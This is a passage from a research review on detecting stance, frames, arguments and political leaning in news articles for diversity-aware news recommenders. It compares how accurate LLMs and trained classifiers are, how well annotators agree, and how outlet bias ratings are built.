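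The three authors ordered the concepts from general to specific using their own judgement. Each scored every concept from 1 to 5 on four properties, then scored them again after discussing disagreements. They then compared their rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was good on how many labels researchers normally use for a concept (0.80) and how much of a text it covers (0.77), but poor on how strongly particular words signal the concept (0.31) and how closely it is tied to a specific person, policy or event (0.26).

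The single line that captures the most variation in the scores accounts for 62 per cent of it, and Daffara and colleagues interpret that line as specificity. The four groups are helpful, but they rest on the scores of three specialists who had just read the same 227 papers and barely agreed on two of the four measurements. Even for how much text a concept covers, the published average and spread for stance imply that one of them scored it 1 (the whole document), another 3 and the third 5 (a phrase or clause).

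### Position and tone

It is easy to mistake the tone of a person's words for their position. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. Someone who writes that they are excited to see Donald Trump leave the White House expresses positive sentiment and a stance against Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" makes the writer's choice clear but contains no emotional words, so the writer could be enthusiastic or resigned.

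*Predicting Stance in Ideological Debate with Rich Linguistic Knowledge* (Hasan and Ng, 2012) gives an example from an online debate on gun rights. The writer asks whether anyone really thinks a federal ban would keep guns from criminals, and concludes: "A firearm ban will only cause deaths of innocent citizens." Daffara and colleagues label the post's sentiment negative and its emotion fear, but the writer supports gun rights, and the negative words are about the ban. The post also contains the phrases "bans guns" and "guns cause death", which sound like opposition to guns because the writer is repeating the other side's opinions to reject them.

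Tone still gives some information about stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) labelled the same tweets for stance and sentiment, and found that sentiment helped software identify stance but was not enough by itself. The two are more likely to differ in news reports, because reporters usually write in a flat tone and leave the feeling to the people they quote.

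### What a frame does

The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the definition of a frame that most later researchers cite. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of it. A frame can have four functions:

- It defines a problem.
- It diagnoses the causes.
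- It makes a moral judgement.
- It suggests a remedy.

A frame need not perform all four functions, and one sentence can perform several. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists using it presented civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

A climate columnist writing about the flight tax might define the problem as emissions, blame cheap tickets, judge that polluters should pay and recommend the tax. A northern resident might define the problem as the distance to a hospital, blame the state for closing the local one, judge that all citizens deserve equal care and recommend an exemption. In the invented report, the minister and Hansen make different moral judgements, but both define the problem as a bill and who should pay it.

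Entman illustrates the power of frames with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. Entman adds that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that the frame influences readers, who bring their own ideas to the text.

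Balancing opposing stances may not give a recommender a diversity of frames, because two opposing stances can share one. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and hardly anybody mentioned negotiation. A recommender that balanced supporters and opponents of immediate war would have shown readers both sides of that debate, but within the same frame.

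Many researchers who build software use "viewpoint" more loosely, sorting articles into a fixed list of frames that work for any issue, such as economy, morality, or health and safety. Baden and Springer (2017), in *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, object that a category as wide as "economy" covers very different interpretations. It would include both the minister's case for funding the railway and a hotel owner's complaint about lost tourists.

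Instead, they ask which background assumptions a frame draws on. They borrow the term "interpretative repertoire" for a shared way of understanding the world, for instance as a marketplace or as a place of negotiated compromise. Two frames add to viewpoint diversity only if they come from different repertoires. The hotel owner and an economist who thinks that higher fares will move passengers to the train both treat travel as a market, so by this test they add less variety than their opposite stances suggest. Hansen, who talks about what the healthy owe to the sick, adds more. The test suits deliberation better than a fixed list, but somebody has to read the debate closely to work out the repertoires.

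### Whose view, and of what

Every viewpoint in a news article belongs to someone, and in straight news that person is rarely the writer. MPQA, a collection of news articles in which people have marked expressions of opinion, therefore labels each opinion with a chain of sources that starts with the writer. For the minister's remark about the railway, the chain runs from the writer to the minister. For the remark that "everybody lives next to a station", it runs from the writer to Hansen to the minister. Software that left out Hansen would record the second remark as the minister's own belief, when only Hansen, her critic, attributes it to her.

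*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (Fadda, Motta and colleagues, 2025) represents each claim with six items: the statement, the person who made it, the article, the outlet, the date and the topic. A recommender with these records could show that an outlet quotes ministers on the tax every week and patients once a year. It could also separate the outlet's position from those of the people it publishes, as when a newspaper runs a guest column that its editors disagree with.

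Defining the target of a viewpoint takes as much care as identifying its holder. Hansen opposes the flight tax that parliament is debating, but she might support one that exempted patients. If the target is "the tax", the software will count her with people who oppose all green taxes. Burnham therefore asks researchers to write down the exact proposition, how to tell whether a text is relevant to it, and what counts as support or opposition.

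Without that, even human readers make mistakes. Burnham cites a standard collection of tweets that people had labelled for their stance on Trump. Two of the tweets supported Univision, a television network that Trump had quarrelled with. Labellers marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only the first group knew about the quarrel. In Burnham's own data, the labellers gave conflicting answers for 19.5 per cent of the texts that mentioned Trump by name and 34 per cent of those that did not.

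### Sentence, article or list

A news article can contain dozens of claims that support different sides. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines how an article's parts relate to the whole. Annotators labelled 2,000 Korean articles on 47 issues, along with 21,650 headlines, opening passages, conclusions and quotations, as supportive, neutral or oppositional. In one article on a ban on dog meat, the headline and opening are supportive and the last paragraph is neutral. The opening also reports that the dog meat trade association strongly opposes the ban. The annotators judged the whole article supportive because the journalist leads with campaigners welcoming the law.

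Lee and colleagues gave stance labels only to analysis and opinion pieces, because straight news is less likely to express an opinion. This is sensible for studying what journalists think, but under this rule the flight-tax report would get no label, although a reader could learn two opposing positions from it. If the software did label the report, it would use "neutral", the same label it would give an article that only states the date of the vote.

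The level of labelling also determines which lists look balanced. Suppose Ingrid's list consists of six reports, each quoting one supporter and one opponent of the tax. Labels for whole articles would make all six neutral, and the list would appear to have no diversity of stance. A list of three columns in favour and three against would appear balanced, although a reader who opened only one column would get only one side. Burnham recommends splitting long texts into segments and labelling the relevant ones, which would reveal the positions in both lists. The number of quotations is also a crude guide to diversity because, as Baden and Springer point out, many speakers can repeat the same few interpretations and a few speakers can offer a wide range.

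### What the reporter leaves out

The invented report never mentions emissions, which are the reason for the tax, or the proposal to exempt the northern districts. Entman considers such omissions as important as what a frame includes, because readers cannot weigh alternatives they know little about. Omissions are especially hard to detect with software, which can count loaded words or measure the space each side gets but has no words to examine when something is left out.

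Researchers disagree about what makes a missing fact an omission. One definition in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) covers facts whose absence would keep a reasonable reader from judging the article's main point fairly, even when every sentence in it is true. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) instead says an article has an omission if it contains nothing about a stakeholder who appears in other articles. This is easier to check, but by this definition almost any short report has an omission.

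*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) describes a method that gathers reports of one event from outlets with different political leanings and splits them into sentences. A model trained on human judgements identifies the sentences that are important to the event. An article's omissions are the important sentences from the other reports that have no equivalent in it. If two other newspapers give the flight tax's expected cut in emissions and the model rates the figure as important, the method would flag its absence from Ingrid's report.

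Comparing outlets reveals an omission only if another outlet has published the missing fact. If no outlet has interviewed the northern residents, the comparison won't reveal their absence, and the people critical theorists worry about most stay invisible. The method also depends on choosing outlets that really differ. Some omissions matter less for a recommender than for a critic of one newspaper, though, because a second article in the list can supply what the first lacks.

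The facts a report includes can also tilt it. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *In Plain Sight*, marked 1,727 biased passages in 300 news articles and found that factual content that could sway readers was more common than loaded language. For example, a journalist can favor one side without using loaded words by quoting its reasons for eight paragraphs and then writing only that critics disagreed.

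### Labels and reasons

Daffara and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing among the concepts. In one of their test cases, a developer wants to build a diverse recommender from news on every subject, and the tree leads to political ideology. This choice is practical because an ideology label needs no target, and the same few labels fit articles on flight taxes, schools and defence.

Such labels leave out the reasons behind a position, which matter most to a publisher that wants deliberation. Suppose one columnist supports the tax because it will cut emissions and another because it will pay for the railway. A third opposes it because people should travel as they like, and a fourth because patients have no train. A stance label would certainly pair the first two and the last two, while a left–right label would probably pair the first two and might pair the last two. Software using either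 label could treat the columns in each pair as interchangeable and show Ingrid only the first and third, so she would never see the argument about patients. Baden and Springer criticise measures based on tone or political slant because people can reach the same position through different interpretations, or share an interpretation and want different things.

Arguments include the reasons for a viewpoint, but they are the hardest of the 15 concepts to extract. Hansen's argument depends on the unstated premise that illness should not cost more in one district than in another, and the software would have to supply that premise. It would also have to recognise the same argument when it appears in another article in completely different words. Nobody can give it a complete list of labels in advance, because people keep thinking of new arguments. Daffara and colleagues describe using argument structure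 to detect perspectives as an open research problem.

Fadda and colleagues take a middle way by defining a viewpoint as a set of claims that agree in meaning and ideology. They extracted 766 claims from British news about immigration from the summer of 2023. An LLM read the claims in batches and proposed viewpoints, which a further step merged into one list that people helped refine. One viewpoint treats immigration as a matter of management, which implies neither support nor opposition. Similarly, "exempt the north" could be a separate viewpoint on the flight tax, and the ten articles would no longer be lost when articles are sorted into two sides. However, the list can only contain viewpoints that journalists have already reported, and someone must decide whether "unfair to patients" and "unfair to the north" are one viewpoint or two.

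Working with claims also makes it possible to separate a writer's values from her factual errors, which software cannot do if it records only whether she supports or opposes a policy. Daffara and colleagues warn against treating fringe or harmful positions as just more points on a spectrum, and suggest that the standard for including a viewpoint should depend on the level. A publisher can include a wide range of values, but accuracy and logic also matter for claims and arguments. For example, a columnist who thinks that freedom to travel matters more than the climate has a place in the debate, but her claim that aircraft emit no carbon dioxide would not deserve equal room.

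## Detecting viewpoints from the text

A recommender can keep the ten articles about the northern districts, or tell a columnist's values from her factual errors, only if software can find these distinctions in the text. Researchers have built three main kinds of software for this: stance detectors, frame classifiers and argument miners. Each requires people to supply different things before it can run, and each fails in different cases.

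### Stance on a named issue

Lee and colleagues used their collection of Korean articles, which includes the reports on the dog meat ban, to build a stance detector that works in four steps. Given an article and the name of an issue, it labels the article supportive, neutral or oppositional. They trained it on 999 articles about 24 issues and tested it on 1,001 articles about 23 other issues, so it could not score well by memorising the vocabulary of one debate.

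1. Software cuts out the headline, the opening paragraph, the last paragraph and the direct quotations.
2. A small language model, which the researchers trained on segments that people had labelled, assigns a stance to each piece.
3. The software writes these stances into the article as tags.
4. An LLM reads the tagged article with a set of instructions and six worked examples, and chooses a label for the whole.

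The best version labelled 68 per cent of the test articles correctly. The three labels were almost equally common, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The same LLM scored 66 per cent without any tags, so the extra steps gained very little. The small model's tags caused much of the error. With the human annotators' tags instead, the same LLM reached 78 per cent and another model reached 84 per cent.

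Removing the tags on the opening paragraph lowered the score most, from 68 to 61 per cent. Removing the tags on quotations made almost no difference, even when those tags were perfect. A good score on whole articles therefore doesn't show that software can find the positions of the people quoted, such as the minister and Hansen.

The errors also tended to understate support. Of the 323 supportive articles in the test, an LLM working without tags labelled 128 neutral and 48 oppositional, so it classified fewer than half correctly. The full system did better but erred in the same direction, so a newspaper that used it would undercount the support for a proposal in its own pages. On a collection of German articles, the best version scored 61 per cent.

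Three of the same researchers, Lee, Han and Park, tested newer LLMs in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (2026), using the 1,816 Korean articles that had appeared with a photograph. From the text alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini 65 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64, while the best older model they trained for the task scored 62. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than the full 2025 system had on nearly the same collection. The three LLMs are small or mid-sized, and stronger ones have come out since.

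Lee, Han and Park got their best result, 75 per cent, by generating a picture for each article. An LLM described a picture that would express the article's framing, including whose interests it should serve, what it should show and what it should leave out. For an article on a labour bill, the description included rusty chains breaking off a worker's wrists. An image generator drew the picture, and a model that reads both text and images chose the label. The picture adds no facts to the article, so the gain probably comes from making the software produce one interpretation before it picks a label. Newspapers' own photographs raised the score by less than a point.

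Neutral articles remained the hardest to classify. Researchers often score each label with F1, which combines the share of articles given the label that deserved it with the share of articles deserving the label that got it. A perfect score is 1. The best system reached 0.81 for oppositional articles and 0.78 for supportive ones, but only 0.65 for neutral ones. This is a problem for newspapers, because so much of what they publish aims to be neutral.

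### Frames from a fixed list

Unlike a stance detector, a frame classifier with a fixed list of frames doesn't need somebody to name the issue first. The most common list has 14 frames, such as economic, morality, and crime and punishment, plus an "other" label. It comes from the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of hand-labelled American news articles on six issues: immigration, tobacco, same-sex marriage, gun control, the death penalty and climate change.

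Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Media Frames*, fine-tuned a multilingual language model on 21,751 examples from this corpus. The resulting classifier calculates a probability for each of the 15 labels, and the most probable one becomes the article's frame. For the flight-tax report, it might give "economic" 0.6 and "fairness and equality" 0.25. The recommender would then record the report only as economic, omitting Hansen's complaint about fairness.

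Three of those researchers, Sourabh Dattawad, Agnese Daffara and Tanise Ceron, then used the classifier in a news recommender in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*. The classifier had identified the correct frame for 67 per cent of American test articles and 53 per cent of 300 Brazilian articles in Portuguese. Always choosing the most common frame would have been correct for 21 and 23 per cent respectively. The classifier was least accurate on abstract or rare frames such as morality, fairness and equality, and quality of life.

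The Portuguese test was lenient. Two people labelled every article, and an answer counted as correct if it matched either person's label. The articles were also all shorter than 300 words and came from the politics and economics sections, so they were close to what the frames were designed for, whereas a real recommender has to label everything a newspaper publishes.

When Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron ran the classifier on 20,738 articles from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, it labelled 33 per cent of them "morality" and 0.27 per cent "political". That is about 56 political articles, although more than 4,000 of the articles came from the newspaper's news section. The table compares some of these shares with the classifier's results for a large set of articles from the Brazilian news site G1, and with the labels that people gave to the 300 articles from that site.

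| Frame | Ekstra Bladet, classifier | G1, classifier | 300 G1 articles, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 33.5% | 9.7% | under 7% |
| Quality of life | 2.6% | 27.5% | under 7% |
| Capacity and resources | 0.6% | 20.1% | under 7% |
| Political | 0.3% | 1.0% | one of the most common |
| Other | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 13% |

The Danish figures may partly reflect Ekstra Bladet's content, since the tabloid publishes a lot about celebrities, crime and sex and may well frame such stories as matters of right and wrong. But the classifier's results on the Brazilian site suggest that the main cause is a failure to transfer. There it assigned nearly half the articles to two frames that human readers rarely used. The readers saw only politics and economics articles, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, the classifier labelled only 1 per cent of the site's articles political, which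 is oddly low when the politics section alone supplies 4 per cent.

The strongest evidence is the row for "other", a label the classifier never used. Sport and entertainment make up a third of the Danish articles, and a person following the guidelines would label a match report "other" because it has no policy frame. The classifier must have assigned match reports and film gossip to frames that political scientists devised for debates such as gun control.

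Nobody has checked the classifier's labels against a sample labelled by Danish readers. In the Portuguese study, each of the two annotators took 27 hours to label 300 articles and earned 445 euros, so a similar check in Danish would cost under 1,000 euros. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron warn that the classifier's mistakes may distort their diversity scores. If the mistakes are consistent, mixing the labels would probably still add variety, since articles with the same wrong label may resemble one another. But it would not be a variety of frames, and an editor could not say what kind of variety it was.

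LLMs make different mistakes from trained classifiers. Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues gave GPT-4o the written guidelines and no training examples, and it scored 46 per cent on the American articles and 59 per cent on the Brazilian ones. The trained classifier had learned how one group of American annotators applied the labels, which helped it only on the articles they had labelled.

### Frames made for one story

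Researchers can also write a new list of frames for each story, which catches more of what the articles argue about. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, did this for American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read 100 articles and agreed on seven frames, such as public health failure and sexual stigma. They then labelled which frames appeared in each of 100 articles and had software label the same articles.

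The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.63 against the first author's labels. An open model from OpenAI reached 0.52, Llama 3.1 reached 0.46 without training examples, and a program that only counts words reached 0.28.

Percentage agreement alone would have hidden these differences. The word-counting program matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time, and Claude 87 per cent. But the average frame appeared in only 20 per cent of the articles, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 80 per cent of the time. Without this baseline, a percentage can mislead anyone choosing software for a recommender.

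Claude did very well on some frames, such as the dispute over whether the name "monkeypox" was racist (0.95), and poorly on others, such as epidemic preparedness (0.42). It mostly did poorly where the human coders had disagreed on their first attempt. The preparedness frame covers both demands for stronger action and resistance to public health measures, so a recommender that balanced frames would treat these opposing views as interchangeable, even if every label were correct.

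Kunjar and colleagues also had an LLM write its own list of frames. Its 11 frames corresponded to five of the seven human ones. When the LLM labelled articles with each list, the results differed even for frames with similar names. The LLM's "global health cooperation" frame covered obstacles to worldwide access to care, while the human "global relations" frame also included calls to put American interests first. An LLM can therefore suggest a first list of viewpoints for a new story, but an editor has to read the articles before using the list.

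Deciding whether an article is about mpox at all was much easier. Every program scored at least 0.80, and the word-counting one reached 0.90. Finding articles about the flight tax should therefore not be a problem, but working out what they say about it is harder.

### Claims and arguments

Argument mining comes closest to what deliberation needs because it looks for reasons. *No NLP Task Should be an Island* (Reuver, Fokkens and Verberne, 2021) describes the usual steps, which other researchers developed using essays. The flight-tax report shows what each step would have to do.

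1. Separate the sentences that argue from those that only report. "Parliament votes in June" drops out.
2. Sort the rest into claims and premises. "It's unfair that being ill costs more up here" is a claim, and "there is no train" is a premise.
3. Link each premise to the claim that it supports or attacks.

A recommender needs a fourth step, which is to match arguments that different articles word differently. Mistakes accumulate across the steps. If each step were right 80 per cent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, all four would be right only 41 per cent of the time.

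The training data are a further problem. Reuver, Fokkens and Verberne point out that argument mining usually relies on comments, tweets, blog posts and debating sites, where people state their opinions openly because they want to win. News writers rarely do so. *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (2026) uses both kinds of data. One of its two collections contains claims, perspectives and evidence, but started from online debate sites. The other contains American news, but its articles are labeled only "left", "right" or "center", with no labels for their arguments.

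LLMs can extract claims without thousands of labelled sentences for training, and Fadda and colleagues used them this way on British news about immigration. The results still need checking, and there is far less evidence for argument mining on news than for stance or frame detection.

### Why a new issue breaks a trained model

News keeps producing debates that no training collection contains. In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021) tested how well BERT, an early language model, handled topics it had not been trained on. They used 25,492 sentences on eight topics from American debates, each labelled as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument. They trained BERT on seven topics and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each topic had been the test topic once.

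BERT's average F1 was 0.62, ranging from 0.53 for abortion and gun control to 0.69 for cloning. That spread is wider than BERT's average lead of 0.10 over a word-counting method, which it barely beat on gun control. On abortion, BERT labelled 44 per cent of the sentences in favour as "against" and only 33 per cent correctly, so a recommender using it would have presented some of one side's arguments as the other's.

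Many of the mistakes involved the argument that innocent people will die. People usually make this argument for gun control but against abortion and the death penalty. So the model classified "Mentally ill patients may be put to death", written by an opponent of the death penalty, as support for executions. It also classified a sentence saying that high-capacity magazines raised the death rate in mass shootings by 63 per cent as an argument against gun control. The model mistook the writer's opposition to the shootings for opposition to the law meant to prevent them.

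The model also lacked background knowledge. American readers know that someone who invokes the Second Amendment probably opposes gun control, but the model could not have learned that from the other seven debates. The same problem would arise with the flight tax, because a model trained on debates about petrol prices would not have learned that people in the far north fly to hospital.

LLMs have changed this because they already contain information about most established debates and can use a written description of a new one. On the 23 Korean issues that no model had trained on, the best LLM prompt beat the best specially trained model by four points in 2025 and nine in 2026. Labelling no longer has to start again with every issue, which matters to a newsroom that may have a day to prepare for a new bill.

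*Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026) still describes issues absent from the training data as an important challenge. It treats stance detection as a question of logic. The software takes the article as a premise and "this text supports the flight tax" as a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Implication counts as support and contradiction as opposition. The method still needs further training on examples of stance, because a statement such as "There is no train" does not logically contradict support for the tax, even though readers of the report understand it as an objection.

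*StanceEval 2026* (2026), an international competition, tests stance detection in Arabic tweets on both related and entirely new targets. Its label "none" covers both tweets with no clear stance and tweets unrelated to the target. A news recommender has to separate these cases. If it is selecting articles about a flight tax, it has to keep a neutral report on the tax and drop a report about football. The competition's main score averages only the results for "favor" and "against", so it measures performance on "none" only indirectly.

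High scores on old debates are also weak evidence of performance on new ones. Kunjar and colleagues warn that LLMs may have been trained on the standard test collections. Their training data cannot cover a debate that began last week. Lee and colleagues encouraged their human annotators to read other articles on the same issue when a stance was unclear, and publishers could give the software those articles too.

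### When people disagree about the label

Every accuracy figure compares software's output with labels that people chose, and people often disagree about the labels. The table shows some of these scores beside the level of agreement among the people who labelled the same texts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The software scores use several measures, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

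| Texts | Task | Software | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean news, 47 issues | Stance, three labels | 68% correct (2025), 75% (2026) | 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the part of the article |
| American news, six issues | Main frame, 15 labels | 67% correct | 0.70 at most |
| Brazilian news | Main frame, 15 labels | 59% correct | 0.78 |
| American news on mpox | Presence of seven frames | Kappa 0.63 | 0.57 at first, 0.84 after discussion |
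| Online texts, eight topics | For, against or no argument | F1 0.62 (2021) | 0.58 to 0.89, depending on the topic |

Software cannot meaningfully do much better than this level of agreement. If two careful readers differ on about one article in five, a program that matches one of them on every article has learned that reader's habits. In the mpox study, Claude agreed with the first author more closely than the two human coders agreed with each other on their first attempt. The coders surpassed Claude's level of agreement only after discussing their differences.

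That discussion makes the label more reliable, but also less like an ordinary reader's judgement. Ingrid has not discussed the articles with anybody or studied a codebook. She is in the position of a coder on the first attempt, so the lower figure may better indicate whether she would recognise the labelled viewpoints.

Some disagreements between annotators are errors, and others are informative. The Brazilian articles had one annotator from Brazil and one from Portugal. When a headline reported an increase in student grants, called *bolsas*, the Portuguese annotator thought it meant the stock exchange, also called *bolsa*, and labelled the article economic. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to grants was a political issue and chose the policy frame. This disagreement arose because one annotator lacked a fact. But when two people who both know the facts disagree over whether a report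 on child benefits is about fairness or quality of life, both may be right. Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues therefore kept both sets of labels instead of merging them.

Their results also suggest that vague categories are hard for software and people alike. The only significant predictor they found of GPT-4o's accuracy on each frame in the American articles was how well human annotators had agreed on it, although GPT-4o had no training on those annotations. Better definitions might help more than a better model. For subjects on which readers really do split, a recommender could store the split, say 60 per cent opposed and 40 per cent neutral, instead of a single label.

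### Scoring political leaning

Many recommenders place each item on a left–right scale instead of identifying its target or frame. LLMs seem to do this well. Ghasemian and colleagues prompted an LLM to score the political leaning of American YouTube videos from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92. This is good enough for roughly sorting political content from left to right in the United States.

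A correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three videos 20, 45 and 70 on a scale where scores above 50 are conservative, and software rates them 35, 60 and 85. The correlation is 1, but the software has rated every video 15 points too conservative and moved the middle one from the liberal side to the conservative side. A recommender that counted videos on either side of 50 would get the balance wrong. A high correlation is also easier to get on a collection that includes both extremes. Most articles in a mainstream newspaper lie closer together than that, and software can separate the ends of a scale well while ordering the middle almost at random.

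The score also has no target, so a video at 60 could support the flight tax or oppose it. Lee and colleagues had the reverse problem when they used stance labels to measure political diversity. They had to decide by hand, for each issue, whether supporting a proposal was progressive, moderate or conservative. Minority positions such as the northern residents' have no natural place on the scale.

In countries with many parties, a single left-right scale may not be enough to describe political leaning. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) places parties and LLMs on a map with two dimensions, taken from an expert survey of party positions. It locates the LLMs by having them predict votes on real parliamentary motions. A party that wants higher taxes and stricter immigration rules has a clear place on such a map,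 but ends up somewhere in the middle of a single left-right scale. Researchers would have to retest the leaning prompt for each country against raters who know its parties.

Ghasemian and colleagues also had an LLM flag conspiratorial or extreme videos so that a recommender could rank them lower. The two main human annotators agreed only moderately on which videos these were, with a kappa of 0.44. The LLM flagged 88 per cent of the videos in the human judges' final set, but only 62 per cent of the videos it flagged were in that set. A recommender that hid everything the LLM flagged would therefore hide many videos that the judges thought acceptable. Unusual opinions are probably most at risk of being hidden by mistake.

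### Whether an LLM's own politics shift its labels

LLMs tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, had several models answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models' answers aligned more closely with left-leaning parties, most clearly for the larger models, and the language of the questions affected the result. Asking a model about its own politics does not reliably reveal this lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models described themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual statements put them on the libertarian left.

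An LLM that gives politically slanted answers does not necessarily label articles with the same slant, just as someone who would vote for the flight tax can still recognise an article that attacks it. Mistakes are more likely in separating neutral articles from partisan ones. A writer who assumes that emissions must fall may seem neutral to readers who share that assumption and one-sided to readers who do not. If an LLM's output reflects one side's assumptions, it could label that side's articles "neutral" too often, and the recommender would then show more of them as background.

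There is still little evidence that a model's political bias affects the labels it assigns. The closest is work cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), in which LLMs' political bias varied with features of the transcripts they were rating. *Navigating the digital spectrum* treats the effect on labels as a separate question, and examines whether telling a model to take on a political role changes how readily it applies a label. The Korean stance results do show lopsided errors, but the software most often misread supportive articles, and support is progressive on some issues and conservative on others.

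*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so there is no neutral point from which to measure bias. A publisher can test for unequal treatment instead. It can swap the parties' names in an article and see whether the label changes, or recruit labellers with different opinions and check whether the software's labels match one group's more closely than another's.

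### What a recommender needs from detection

Stance labels for whole articles are now good enough to help an editor search an archive, and leaning scores can sort American political content roughly. A recommender that chooses articles without an editor checking each label needs more:

- The software should label positions on a written proposition, and keep "neutral about the tax" apart from "not about the tax".
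- It has to find positions that nobody listed beforehand, such as the call to exempt the north.
- Its makers should test it on issues it has not met, and publish the score for the worst issue along with the average.
- The publisher needs a test on its own articles, in its own language and from every section. A few hundred labelled by hand would already show whether a third of them really are about morality.
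- Scores should correct for chance, and appear next to the agreement between people who have not yet discussed the articles.
- Each position needs its own error rate. Thirty mistakes that all fall on one side, or on the smallest group, distort a list more than thirty spread evenly.
- The software must be able to return "unsure" and pass the article to an editor.

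## Labelling articles by their outlet or their readers

Software can also give an article a political leaning without analysing its text, by copying the leaning of the outlet that published it or inferring one from the people who read it. Both methods take little computation, work in any language and need no model trained on old debates. But they produce only a general leaning, which doesn't show the article's position on a specific issue such as the flight tax.

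### How companies rate outlets

AllSides, an American company, rates each outlet as Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right, based on a score from −6 to +6. Scores between −0.99 and +0.99 count as Center. The company sets scores mainly through editorial reviews and blind surveys. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's homepage, headlines and articles, discuss them, and each choose a score. In a blind survey, ordinary Americans rate articles without knowing where they come from. AllSides averages the answers within each political group before averaging across groups. Otherwise, a survey with many liberals might rate a left-wing outlet as Center because it shared their views. "Center" therefore means the middle of American opinion, and an outlet with that rating can still get its facts wrong.

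Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* starts from single articles. Three analysts, who describe themselves as left, centre and right, score the same article for reliability and bias and discuss any differences. The article's rating is the average of their scores. The outlet's score is a weighted average of its articles' ratings, in which low-quality and highly biased articles count for more. Ad Fontes keeps the weights secret, so outsiders cannot recalculate the score. It has rated more than 94,600 articles and programmes from over 4,770 sources, or about 20 per source, although popular outlets have several hundred. A third company, Media Bias/Fact Check, considers an outlet's wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation, according to Jaradat and colleagues.

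Ground News, a news aggregator, takes its outlet labels from these three companies. *The Business of Balance* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Ground News presented the news that Florida would end vaccine mandates for schools. Of the 69 articles the site had found, 55 per cent came from outlets rated as centre, such as CNBC, 37 per cent from left-leaning outlets such as the Associated Press, and 5 per cent from right-leaning ones such as the New York Post. Readers saw these shares as a coloured bar above the list of articles. A separate feed called Blindspot collects stories that one side has covered much more than the other.

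Ingrid can use such a feed to find stories that her usual newspapers have ignored. But the shares depend on which outlets the site tracks. If it tracks few right-leaning outlets, an event may get only three or four articles from them and look neglected on the right even if every outlet covered it. The count also shows only whether an outlet published an article, not what the article left out.

### An average that misses most articles

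Outside checks suggest that the ratings put outlets in a sensible order. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) compared the ratings with scores that annotators gave to 15 articles from each outlet. One annotator's averages correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores and at 0.93 with Ad Fontes's. If the outlets were the same in both comparisons, the two companies' scores would have to correlate with each other at 0.7 or more. However, the check covered only seven outlets for one company and eight for the other. On a larger scale, *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used ChatGPT to score coverage of 9,982 news events, and the average scores for outlets that AllSides labels left, centre and right fell in that order.

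Hernandes (2024) gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 news sites, and the model's labels correlated at 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4's training data probably included the published ratings. The result still shows how closely a rating follows an outlet's reputation.

Ratings can also change abruptly. AllSides (2026) introduced a faster kind of review, in which six people independently rate 15 headlines and seven full articles. The first outlet reviewed this way, The Bulwark, moved from Lean Right to Left, skipping the two categories in between. Conservative critics of Donald Trump founded the site, and the articles that reviewers cited as Left attacked his administration. On a single left-right scale, conservatives who oppose a Republican president can be rated as left. A recommender that used the outlet's rating would have switched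 every Bulwark article from right to left at once.

Even a correct outlet rating can mislabel most of the outlet's articles. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) had two raters score American articles from 2019 from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing) without telling them the outlet. Differences between outlets accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation in slant, and differences among articles from the same outlet accounted for the other 70 per cent. These figures are corrected for the raters' inconsistency, which would otherwise have been counted as variation within outlets.

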